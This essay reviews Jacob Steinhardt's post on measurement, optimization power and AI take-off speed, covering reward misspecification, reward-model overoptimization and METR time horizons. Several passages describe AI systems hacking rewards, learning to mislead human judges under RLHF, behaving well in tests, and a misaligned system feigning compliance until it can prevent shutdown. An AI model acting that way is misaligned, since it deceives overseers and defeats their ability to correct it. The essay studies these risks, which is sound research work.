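# Jacob Steinhardt on measurement, optimization and AI take-off speed

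## The post and its case for measuring machine learning systems

*Measurement, Optimization, and Take-off Speed* (2021) is a blog post by Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician and machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. It was on his blog, Bounded Regret, by the summer of 2021. On 10 September he reposted it on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, where it received 48 points and four comments. Steinhardt argues that machine-learning researchers should measure far more than they do. He applies this advice to optimization power, which is how strongly a process pushes outcomes toward an objective. He proposes two measures of it and uses them to ask how quickly AI might surpass human ability.

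Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley* (2021), the notes to a podcast interview from that June, describes Steinhardt as an assistant professor whose main interest is designing systems that are reliable and aligned with human values. His topics included robustness, reward hacking (a system earns its reward without doing the job the reward was meant to represent) and scalable alignment (supervising systems on work that people struggle to check). He had also just published a test of language models covering mathematics, US history, law and other subjects, so he was building benchmarks himself when he urged the field to look beyond them. In October 2024, a founders' letter posted from his LessWrong account, jsteinhardt, introduced Transluce, a lab that builds tools for examining AI systems.

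The "take-off" of the title is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Its speed matters because a slower take-off gives people more chance to notice and correct problems. Speed can be measured in calendar time, but *Redefining Fast Takeoff* looks instead at what humanity does between human-level AI and superintelligence, such as how many AI safety papers it publishes. In *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the dispute as one about the economy. He says most people in the field expect explosive growth eventually but disagree about how large AI's impact will be before then. On the slow view, general AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year in the years leading up to that growth.

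### Benchmarks and measurements

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, used to compare systems. In ImageNet, the best-known example, a program labels photographs and is scored on the share it labels correctly. Measurement is broader and includes any way of getting data that help answer a question about a model, even if the data do not rank it against others.

Benchmarks are good at ranking models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a test of this using a dataset called ImageNot. Its creators filled it with noisy material from the web and made it as different from ImageNet as they could, except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The scores, however, do not carry over, even between similar datasets. A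 benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how good a model is, which is usually closer to what we need to know when judging danger.

Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the top score. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests moving to open-ended problems, such as how well an AI system can handle the later stages of training another model. On such problems, a human result is only a reference point, and each task is worth studying on its own.

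Steinhardt spelled out the distinction in a later essay on measuring and forecasting AI risks, which accompanied a call for grant proposals he wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He argues there that datasets are useful for more than benchmarking. For example, Alethea Power and colleagues used small, algorithmically generated datasets to discover "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly learns to generalize after a great many training steps. He also argues that measurement involves more than feeding a model inputs and recording its outputs, which he compares to studying an organism only by its behavior. Researchers can also visualize the features inside a network, calculate how much particular training data influenced it, or randomize parts of it and see what changes.

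### Three supports for measuring "pretty much anything"

Sudhanshu, a contributor to a weekly AI alignment newsletter run by DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, summarized the 2021 post there. According to the summary, Steinhardt recommends the habit of measuring "pretty much anything you can think of" and believes that machine-learning researchers badly neglect it. He draws on the history of science, engineering and policy, the useful properties of measurement, and his own research. Sudhanshu does not attribute to him the stronger claim that a capability improves quickly once someone can measure it.

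The summary's historical example is X-ray crystallography, which contributed to rapid progress in molecular biology. The method works because X-rays have wavelengths about as short as the distances between atoms. The atoms in a crystal form repeating layers, and waves reflected from neighboring layers reinforce one another only at angles that satisfy nλ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between layers, θ the angle of the beam to the layers and n a whole number. An experimenter who knows the wavelength and measures the angles can solve for d. The brightness of the reflections helps show where the atoms sit within the repeating unit.

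Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1952 photograph of DNA shows how useful such data could be. Its cross-shaped pattern suggested a helix. The spacings in the pattern indicated that the helix made a full turn every 34 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter) and had one step every 3.4 ångströms, so each turn had ten steps. James Watson and Francis Crick published their double-helix model the next year.

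"Rapid" needs some qualification. Public Health Post's *Can Science Be Done More Efficiently?* treats the 1953 discovery of DNA's structure as the culmination of almost a hundred years of work. William Astbury and Florence Bell had X-ray pictures of DNA and its spacing of about 3.4 ångströms by 1938, but did not arrive at the double helix. Work on proteins was even slower. Stephen Burley, a structural biologist interviewed by Miller in *Accelerating X-ray Crystallography*, recalled that a complete model of a single protein typically took 20 person-years when he entered the field. The worst delay was in growing a usable crystal. The example therefore supports investing in a new instrument over decades more than it supports the hope that a quick measurement will settle a question.

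It is also a success, and successes alone cannot show how often measuring goes wrong. Phrenology is an obvious failure to compare it with. Nineteenth-century phrenologists diligently measured skulls. They started from the sound idea that particular regions of the brain serve particular functions, but then assumed that the size of a region controls the strength of its function and that a bump on the skull reveals the size of the region. Both assumptions were false, and measuring more skulls would not have corrected them. A different kind of measurement could have helped, such as Pierre Flourens's experiments in the 1820s, in which he removed parts of animals' brains and observed what the animals could no longer do. Phrenology is therefore evidence against the idea that any measurement is progress, but much weaker evidence against measuring many different things.

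Steinhardt's second argument is that measurements act as interlocking constraints that help expose errors in a theory. A theory can often be adjusted to fit one observation, but fitting several unrelated ones at once is much harder. A model of DNA, for example, had to fit both the X-ray spacings and the rules of ordinary chemistry. It also had to fit Erwin Chargaff's finding that adenine and thymine occur in nearly equal amounts, as do guanine and cytosine. Shortly before Watson and Crick, Linus Pauling and Robert Corey proposed a triple helix with the phosphate groups packed into its center, but those groups normally carry negative charges and would push one another apart.

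It is hard to know what an observation measures. *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* argues that an experiment with a yes-or-no result usually gives almost no information about its intended subject, because the result depends on something the experimenter never considered. One of its examples is CoinRun, a video game for testing AI agents. In the usual version, the coin always lies at the far right of the level, so an agent can score as well by learning to run right as by learning to find coins. The exceptions the essay allows are mostly cases where people already understand the system well. This is awkward for Steinhardt, who recommends measurement most strongly where understanding is poor.

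Steinhardt could reply with the idea of interlocking constraints. Moving the coin and running the agent again gives a second, different measurement, which separates two explanations that the first could not. But this takes more thought than "measure anything" suggests, and people still misread careful measures. For example, the evaluation group METR estimates AI "time horizons", which many readers took to mean how long an AI can work unaided. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa, a main author of the measure, explains that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. The error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

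For the third support, Steinhardt's own research, the summary points to *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off*, a 2020 paper he wrote with Zitong Yang, Yaodong Yu, Chong You and Yi Ma. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, on different samples of data. Bias is the error of the average prediction. Variance is how much the predictions scatter from one training sample to the next. Leaving aside noise in the data,

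expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Larger neural networks kept performing better, although according to textbooks a larger model has lower bias and higher variance, so its error should rise again beyond some size. Yang and colleagues measured bias and variance separately. They split the training data into parts, trained a copy of the network on each part and compared the copies' predictions. They used the variation in the predictions to calculate the variance, then subtracted it from the total error to get the squared bias. As the networks got wider, bias fell steadily, as expected, but variance rose and then fell. Depending on the relative sizes of the two, the total error can fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called "double descent".

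This is the most persuasive of the three supports, as far as an anecdote can persuade. A fairly simple measurement showed that an apparent contradiction between theory and practice came from a mistake about one term of an equation, and it did so without ranking any models. But researchers remember the projects that worked, and Yang and colleagues already knew from a century of statistics which two quantities to measure.

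The published reactions were friendly. Sudhanshu thought the post explained poignantly why measurement matters, said mainstream researchers could work on its ideas right away, and wanted to see the technique tried on other "contentious, fuzzy concepts". Shah broadly agreed and was most hopeful about using measurement to check whether theoretical arguments about AI hold in practice, and to convince other people when they do. Neither asked how often measurement misleads. Steinhardt does not want data to replace argument. In a later comment in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, he guessed that machine-learning researchers rely on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy to make predictions. He recommended a split closer to half and half, and put himself at 70–30.

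### Risks that have not yet arrived

A more serious objection to measurement as a safeguard is that the worst outcomes may give no data until they happen. Steinhardt discusses three versions of this objection in the later essay. Reward hacking might stay under control, with few warning signs, until AI systems are clever enough to fool people consistently. To avoid being shut down, a misaligned system might do what people want until it has the resources to prevent a shutdown. History is also full of shocks that people failed to handle, such as the 2008 financial crisis.

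His answer to the first two is to study analogous failures now. Researchers can't test a superhuman system against today's experts, so they can instead test an ordinary system against weak supervisors, such as crowd workers short of time. Steinhardt later worked on a similar study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), for which the computer science bibliography dblp lists him as one of nine co-authors. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After training on human feedback (RLHF), the model was no better at the tasks but was better at persuading the judges. They accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

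The answer seems right for this first version, which depends on the gap between the system and whoever checks it. An experimenter can widen that gap today by weakening the checker. The second version is harder because it depends on whether the system has a real opportunity to take control, and no one can safely supply that in a test. A system that recognizes a test can also behave well in it for the same reason that it is dangerous. Researchers can test their tools by building models that misbehave only under some condition and seeing whether the tools catch them, but they learn little this way about how often such a model would arise by itself.

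Steinhardt's own expectations add to the difficulty. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, restates his view that future systems will often acquire abilities nobody designed, just because they are larger. If so, the failure that matters may have no analogue in current models. He sees measurement as more than extending a trend line, and the later essay cites grokking and experiments in which AI agents abruptly begin to hack their rewards as proof that measurement can reveal sudden changes. But finding one threshold does not show where the next one is. He has since called it an open question whether such jumps occur in large systems at all, since many factors acting together might smooth them out. Smoother change would make analogues in current models more useful.

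On historical shocks, Steinhardt replies that people who measured did better than people who did not. Most polls showed a close US presidential election in 2016, while most pundits dismissed Donald Trump. By December 2005, six-month-old subprime mortgages had unusually high delinquency rates. These two cases were chosen with hindsight, so they leave out false alarms. In both, the measure was also closely related to the outcome, since pollsters asked voters how they would vote and late payments are an early stage of default. Measures of AI risk are seldom so closely related to what they are supposed to predict.

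The essay also claims that measuring a harm makes it easier to mobilize resources and creates political pressure to change course. In the mortgage case, the delinquency figures came more than two years before the worst of the crisis, but lenders kept issuing subprime mortgages in huge volumes through 2006.

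## Two proposed measures of optimization power

Arguments about AI risk often depend on optimization power. One common argument is that the more powerful an optimizer is, the more damage a small mistake in its goal will do. But the people who make such arguments have rarely quantified that power. Sudhanshu notes in the newsletter that a few people had discussed measuring it before Steinhardt, with little sign of interest from academia.

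### Earlier definitions

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped much of the early debate about AI risk, proposed counting how improbable an outcome is. He starts with a ranking of all possible outcomes and works out what share of them are at least as good as the one the optimizer achieved. The optimization power, in bits, is

log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved).

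An outcome in the top millionth takes about 20 bits of selection, and one in the top trillionth takes about 40. Yudkowsky used a logarithm because real achievements are often far rarer than one in a trillion. A trillion random shufflings of the letters in a book would not produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

He conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and offered the definition as an ideal to approximate. The calculation requires knowing what the optimizer prefers, what else could have happened, and how likely each possibility was without the optimizer. These are easy to specify for thirty coin flips but very hard for a company or a language model.

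In the comments, one reader also pointed out that the count ignores how many attempts the optimizer made. Another suggested that finding the highest of many peaks seems harder than climbing the only hill in a landscape, even if the two summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that this concerns effort, while he was measuring the result. A third reader noted that a modest count can be evidence against an optimizer. If any real optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests that none was at work.

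A solution can also be much rarer than another without being much better. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's but only slightly better, and he wrote that such an AI is not one to fear.

For machine learning, the most relevant criticism came from David Manheim in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019). Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their parameters in whatever direction reduces error fastest. This method searches near the current parameters and never ranks the whole space. It might search one small region in great detail and miss a far better one that a coarser search would have found. Manheim thought the coarser searcher was clearly more powerful, but did not know how to express this in Yudkowsky's terms. A commenter suggested measuring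 how much training narrows the range of parameters a network could end up with. Manheim replied that this measure could not easily be compared with Yudkowsky's, which concerns states of the world.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to reach a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Examples include a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl and a team that can recover from a storm or a late delivery while building a house. This definition suggests measuring optimization by how much disturbance the system can take, instead of using the count. But *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) questions whether one intuitive number could capture this, because a system can resist one kind of disturbance and be fragile to another. For example, a particle on the other side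 of the world almost never affects a computer, unless it becomes a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the computer's memory.

Researchers kept looking for a general theory after Steinhardt's post. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott (2023) hoped for something like Claude Shannon's theory of information, which made a vague idea measurable on a single scale that works everywhere. Steinhardt's measures are less ambitious, but they don't require a list of possible worlds, and researchers can try them on existing systems.

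### Outer Optimization

Outer Optimization is the change in performance on the original objective when a system trains on a perturbed one. To measure it, a researcher takes the intended objective, f, and makes an altered version, g. She trains one copy of the system on f and another on g, keeping the design, data and amount of computing the same. She then scores both copies on f:

Outer Optimization = f-score of the copy trained on f − f-score of the copy trained on g.

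A stronger optimizer should usually lose more. Two similar objectives favor the same behavior in most ordinary situations, so improving one tends to improve the other at first. They conflict in unusual situations, which a weak optimizer seldom reaches. Limited resources make this worse. Suppose a delivery company cares about speed and safety but rewards its routing system only for speed. At first the system can save time by cutting out pointless detours, without reducing safety. After those easy gains are used up, it can go faster only by taking risks.

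In an invented example, a weak system scores 90 out of 100 on the intended objective when it trains on that objective, and 85 when it trains on the altered version. A strong system scores 95 and 70. Outer Optimization is the gap between the two scores, so it is 5 points for the weak system and 25 for the strong one. The strong system scores higher than the weak one when both train on the intended objective, but lower when both train on the altered version.

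Those numbers alone do not show that the second system is the stronger optimizer. Its altered objective may have been further from the original, or its design may be so brittle that any change to its training makes it fail. Training also involves chance, and another run might have scored 80. A weak learner can even do better on the real objective when trained on an altered one. For example, game designers sometimes give a learning agent extra points for approaching a goal, because an agent that earns points only at the goal may never find it.

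A second score would help separate these explanations. If the strong system gets 99 on the altered objective and 70 on the intended one, it has learned to exploit the difference. If it does badly on both, its training has gone wrong. Running each test several times, with the same set of alterations for both systems, would resolve much of the remaining ambiguity.

The size of a perturbation is harder to measure. The obvious measure, how often the two objectives disagree on typical data, can be badly misleading. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied systems that learn a reward from data and then optimize it. They proved that a sufficiently small average error in the learned reward guarantees a good result. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic datasets for which the optimized system can still do very badly. The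 main reason is that optimization changes what the system does, so it ends up in situations that were rare in the data. The size of a perturbation therefore depends partly on which situations the optimizer leads to, which is awkward for a measure that tries to hold the perturbation constant and vary the optimizer.

### Experiments with flawed rewards

Steinhardt soon worked on a similar experiment. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and an Atari game. They made the agents more capable in several ways, such as using larger networks or training for longer, and tracked both the flawed reward and the true reward.

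In one traffic simulation, an agent controls a car joining a highway. The true objective is a short average commute time, but the agent's reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, because merging slows down the many cars already on the highway. Stopping raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car never arrived.

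More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, as one would expect from exploitation but not from brittleness. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once the agents passed a certain level of capability. The experiment supports the reasoning behind Outer Optimization, assuming that larger networks and longer training mean more optimization. The choice of perturbation also matters, since some flawed rewards did little harm.

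In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the same problem in language models. Developers often train a "reward model" to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Paying people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its outputs. They then optimized language models against the small reward models and checked the results with the large one, which they called the "gold" model.

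One of their methods, best-of-n, draws n answers and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest. This is close to Yudkowsky's count, with the model's ordinary answers as the baseline, so choosing the best of 1,024 takes ten bits of selection. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the model itself. For both methods, they measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model's answers and the original's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

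The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain vanishes entirely at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Beyond that point, the language model is worse than before anyone optimized it. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline.

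So more optimization eventually did more damage, but a more capable optimizer did not. When Gao and colleagues optimized a larger language model, it started out better and gained less, and its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence as the smaller model's. The gap between the small reward model's predictions and the gold model's scores was also similar. This is hard to reconcile with the traffic result if "stronger optimizer" means "larger network". A single Outer Optimization score could conflate the amount of training pressure with the ability of the system being trained.

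KL divergence doesn't provide a common unit either. Gao and colleagues ran into Manheim's difficulty in an experiment, where reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for a similar improvement. They therefore warned against using this distance to compare how much optimization different methods perform.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments as the standard. The formula above had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fit about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation. They also found that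 smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. A weaker model can thus exploit a flaw in the objective more than a stronger one does, if the flaw is crude enough. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and might have made it worse.

The effect of the amount of data is still unclear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of preference judgments but found no clean law for its effect. The paper focuses on how much overoptimization limits the performance developers can achieve, rather than why it happens, and its eventual goal is accurate scaling laws. For Outer Optimization, such laws would help show how much of a fall in performance comes from the reward data and how much from the optimizer.

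### Inner Adaptation

Inner Adaptation is how much a trained system improves during use, with its parameters fixed. The post's example is a language model's log-loss on the next sentence after it has seen X sequences. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next, so a lower figure means a better prediction. If L(X) is the average loss after X sequences, then

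Inner Adaptation after X sequences = L(0) − L(X).

By the tenth chapter of a novel, a model has the characters' names and the author's habits in its input and can use them to better predict the next sentence. Its parameters haven't changed, so the improvement is gone if it starts the novel again without the earlier text. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent would be the difference in score between an early round and a later one. An agent that keeps notes in a file and reads them back would also count, since its parameters stay the same.

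As with Outer Optimization, the bare difference can mislead, because the tenth chapter may be easier to predict than the first. A fairer test measures the loss on the same sentence twice, once after the real preceding text and once after unrelated text of the same length. Even then, a lower loss does not show what kind of adaptation took place. Ten lines of French may lower the loss only because the model can now identify the language, which it already learned in training. To test for new learning, a researcher could invent a language or a game whose rules appear nowhere in the training data. Text is also predictable only up to a limit, so a model that starts close to that limit has little room to improve.

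The word "inner" can cause confusion with the mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term "mesa-optimizer", stressed the difference between the loss function people train a model on and the objective the model learns to follow. He used "outer alignment" for the problem of matching the loss function to human goals, and "inner alignment" for the problem of matching the model's own objective to the loss function.

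Inner Adaptation requires no such objective. A language model can get better at predicting a novel without pursuing any goal in the world. Conversely, a learned chess player might search thousands of moves ahead to win, yet play its hundredth game exactly as it played its first, which would make it a mesa-optimizer with no Inner Adaptation from one game to the next. A system can have both, since searching for a better strategy is one way to adapt, but a high Inner Adaptation score does not show whether the system has goals or what they are.

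Catherine Olsson and colleagues used a score very close to Steinhardt's example in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They took a model's average loss on the 500th token of a text (a token is a word or piece of a word) and subtracted its average loss on the 50th. A negative score means the model predicts better when it has more preceding text. They calculated the score repeatedly during training, for models ranging from tiny ones to one with 13 billion parameters.

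In models with more than one layer, the score improved abruptly early in training. At the same time, the models developed "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If "Dalloway" followed "Mrs" earlier in the text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. The measure had detected a sudden change in how the models worked, and Olsson and colleagues could look inside the models for a cause.

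After that, the score settled at about −0.4 nats (the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms), so the models gave the correct token roughly one and a half times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The score was almost the same for small models and for models hundreds of times their size, because the large models were better at both positions by about the same margin. Much of their advantage appeared within the first few dozen tokens, which the score leaves out. They might extract more from a short passage, or they might know more about the world beforehand. Plotting the loss at every position avoids the arbitrary starting point, and tests on invented tasks could help separate quick learning from prior knowledge.

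## What the two measures imply for take-off speed

Steinhardt's post closes with an argument about take-off that uses both measures. Sudhanshu's summary in Rohin Shah's newsletter gives it in a few sentences, which break down as follows:

1. Training (the process behind Outer Optimization) and adaptation during use (Inner Adaptation) are both continuous processes.
2. They work on very different time-scales, and in 2021 training was much the quicker.
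3. Evolution took billions of years to produce creatures as good at rapid adaptation as humans.
4. If Inner Adaptation turns out to grow exponentially and comes to dominate AI progress, take-off could be fast.

"Quicker" presumably refers to the amount of progress rather than elapsed time, since a language model adapts to a prompt in seconds, while training a large one takes months. In 2021 nearly all year-to-year improvement came from training new models, and a model lost whatever it had learned from a prompt when the conversation ended.

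Steinhardt treated the possibility that Inner Adaptation would grow exponentially as a reason to measure it early and sensitively, since a rise might warn of imminent risks. He did not forecast that such growth would happen.

A hypothetical example shows why an early measure could be useful. Suppose training adds 10 units of ability every year. Adaptation adds 0.1 units a year at first, but its rate doubles annually, so after t years the rate is 0.1 × 2ᵗ units a year.

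| Year | Training (units a year) | Adaptation (units a year) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.8 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| 7 | 10 | 12.8 | 22.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 102.4 | 112.4 |

Adaptation overtakes training when 2ᵗ = 100, between years six and seven. Three years before that, it is an eighth as large as training. Adaptation grows eightfold in the first three years, but someone who tracks only the total sees a rise of 7%, which noise could easily hide.

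The amount of warning depends on how fast the quantity doubles. If it doubles every T years, a measure that is k times as sensitive detects it T log₂ k years sooner. Tenfold sensitivity gives 3.3 years of extra warning in this example, but only about 13 months if the doubling time is four months.

Christiano wants an early indicator for a similar reason. In paulfchristiano's Shortform, he notes that on both the slow and the fast view, AI has a large effect on total economic output only fairly close to explosive growth. He therefore suggests looking at the economic impact of AI systems themselves, before AI is powerful enough to double output each year.

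Real measurements would be harder to interpret than the table. A quantity that has doubled three times may be at the start of an S-shaped curve that soon flattens. The example also puts both processes in the same units. Steinhardt's two measures have different units, so it is not obvious how to tell when one has overtaken the other. Olsson and colleagues calculated a score much like Inner Adaptation and found it nearly the same for small and large models, so that version of the measure showed no growth to extrapolate.

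### Whether the growth would be continuous

Measuring early helps only if there is already something to measure. Soon after the post, Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, described several abrupt changes in machine learning, one of which concerned Inner Adaptation. Researchers gave GPT-3 models of various sizes a few example translations in the input and then asked for a new translation. Their score on BLEU, a standard rating of translation quality, rose from 5 to 25 as the models grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters. Nobody had trained the models specifically to learn from examples this way.

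Another of his cases was grokking. After 1,000 training steps, some small networks solved all their training problems but almost no new ones. Accuracy on new problems began to rise suddenly after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million. Steinhardt expected trends to break more and more often, although he admitted that his list of examples probably suffered from selection bias.

But he has left open whether such jumps occur in large systems. If they don't, an early measure of Inner Adaptation is more likely to work. Take-off could still be fast, though, since the growth in the table has no jumps either.

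### The analogy with evolution

Life on Earth is nearly four billion years old, and our species is about 300,000 years old. People went from the first farms to spacecraft in roughly 12,000 years, with little genetic change. A slow optimization process can therefore produce a much faster one, but this example doesn't show whether training a neural network is likely to do the same.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues that human evolution is a very bad guide to AI training. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical leap in an AI's abilities that its alignment fails to keep up with.) Evolution selects among creatures that each learn from scratch. A creature's brain goes through billions of learning steps before evolution takes a single step, and nearly all of what the creature learned is lost when it dies. Progress was bound to jump once humans could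 use culture and technology to build on what the previous generation had learned.

AI developers instead train models by gradient descent, which adjusts the same network repeatedly, so each step builds on the last. If the human leap came from ending an enormous waste of learning, and AI training has no such waste, we can infer little about AI from the size of that leap.

Pope adds that to repeat the human case, a developer would have to build an inner optimizer whose objective ignores human values, give it billions of times as much optimization power as the outer one, and let it run unsupervised. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would exclude any precedent whose mechanism we understand and which doesn't apply directly to AI, and he doubts that skeptics would accept such a rule elsewhere. He is right that a leap could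 happen for other reasons, but anyone who infers a fast take-off from evolution still needs grounds for thinking that one of them applies.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers a candidate in a reply to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, kept improving without new training data when their developers ran them for longer. Language models at the time couldn't improve this way, and training them repeatedly on the same text soon stopped helping. Byrnes sees human history as more like AlphaZero, because no outside intelligence gave people bigger brains or better training data while they were inventing science, whereas language models improve because people keep making them bigger and giving them better data.

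This is a better reason to expect a fast take-off than the analogy alone, but it creates a problem for Steinhardt's early warning. AlphaZero learns by changing its parameters, while Inner Adaptation measures only improvement that happens with the parameters fixed. A language model that learned to train itself in the same way could take off without any rise in Inner Adaptation.

Pope's objection also applies less well to AI systems in use than in training. A model that works out a method during a conversation normally loses it when the conversation ends, much as an animal's learning dies with it. Agents that save notes for other agents could keep more of what they learn, as people did through culture. They would probably gain less from this than our ancestors did, because models start with much of what people have written down.

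### Time horizons

The best-known record of AI progress since 2021 is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR's researchers first time people with relevant expertise on each task. They then have the agent attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to its results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is how long the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t = h, the chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred software tasks and also gives the horizon for 80% success.

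Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

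*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) still found rapid progress, but also found that it was getting harder to measure. One difficulty is finding tasks that are long enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks used for the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR has had to add longer ones.

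So an important capability is growing exponentially, but the time horizon doesn't show which of Steinhardt's two processes is responsible. Suppose an agent fixes a difficult bug. It may have recognized the bug from its training, or it may have tried three repairs, read the error messages and worked out a fourth. Either way, it counts as one success. Kwa and colleagues thought the gains came mainly from greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is Inner Adaptation, but greater reliability could come from either process.

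Reasoning models mix the two even more. Developers train these models to write out long chains of thought before they answer, so training improves what the model does during use. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be narrower than it appears from the headline figures, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics.

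Stopping a model from writing out its reasoning can separate the processes, at least partly. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the time horizon without a chain of thought has doubled about once a year, compared with every seven months for ordinary horizons. If the two figures were comparable, the ratio of the ordinary horizon to the one without a chain of thought would double about every 17 months, so the benefit of working through a problem during use would be growing exponentially. But the tasks differ, and METR's agents also have tools, so the comparison is only weak evidence of this.

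GPT-6 Astra weakens the hint. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's model can probably manage tasks of 15 to 40 minutes without written reasoning. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test. The researchers' earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Evidently, what a model can do without written reasoning can also improve suddenly.

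Varying the time an agent has to work would be a more direct test. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents knew a great deal at the start but made poor use of extra time. Agents have improved greatly since then. To tell how much of the improvement is Inner Adaptation, one would need to measure how each model's score rises with more time, and whether that rise has become steeper in successive models.

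### AI that speeds up AI research

Agents can also contribute to take-off by helping people train the next model. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, jsteinhardt reported that research engineers he spoke to were already getting more than threefold speed-ups from AI assistants. He thought programmers' productivity had been growing exponentially for about two years, so the trend in time horizons already included this effect, and adding a further acceleration would count it twice.

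Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found the figure very surprising. He programmed most days, in work that suited AI assistance particularly well, and put his own speed-up at perhaps 1.5 times, or twice in a good week. The forecaster Eli Lifland also thought the real figure was well below three. Even if a threefold speed-up were right for engineering, he argued, AI progress as a whole would speed up much less, because researchers also do other work and have to wait for computing power, and because about half of normal progress comes from having more of that power.

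Arithmetic supports Lifland. If writing code takes a third of a project's time and becomes three times as fast, the project takes 1/3 ÷ 3 + 2/3 = 7/9 as long, a speed-up of less than 30%. Steinhardt agreed that he had meant only coding. He checked again with someone, who confirmed that writing code had become three times as fast but was now held up waiting for experiments to run.

Self-reports are also poor evidence of how much AI speeds up work. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

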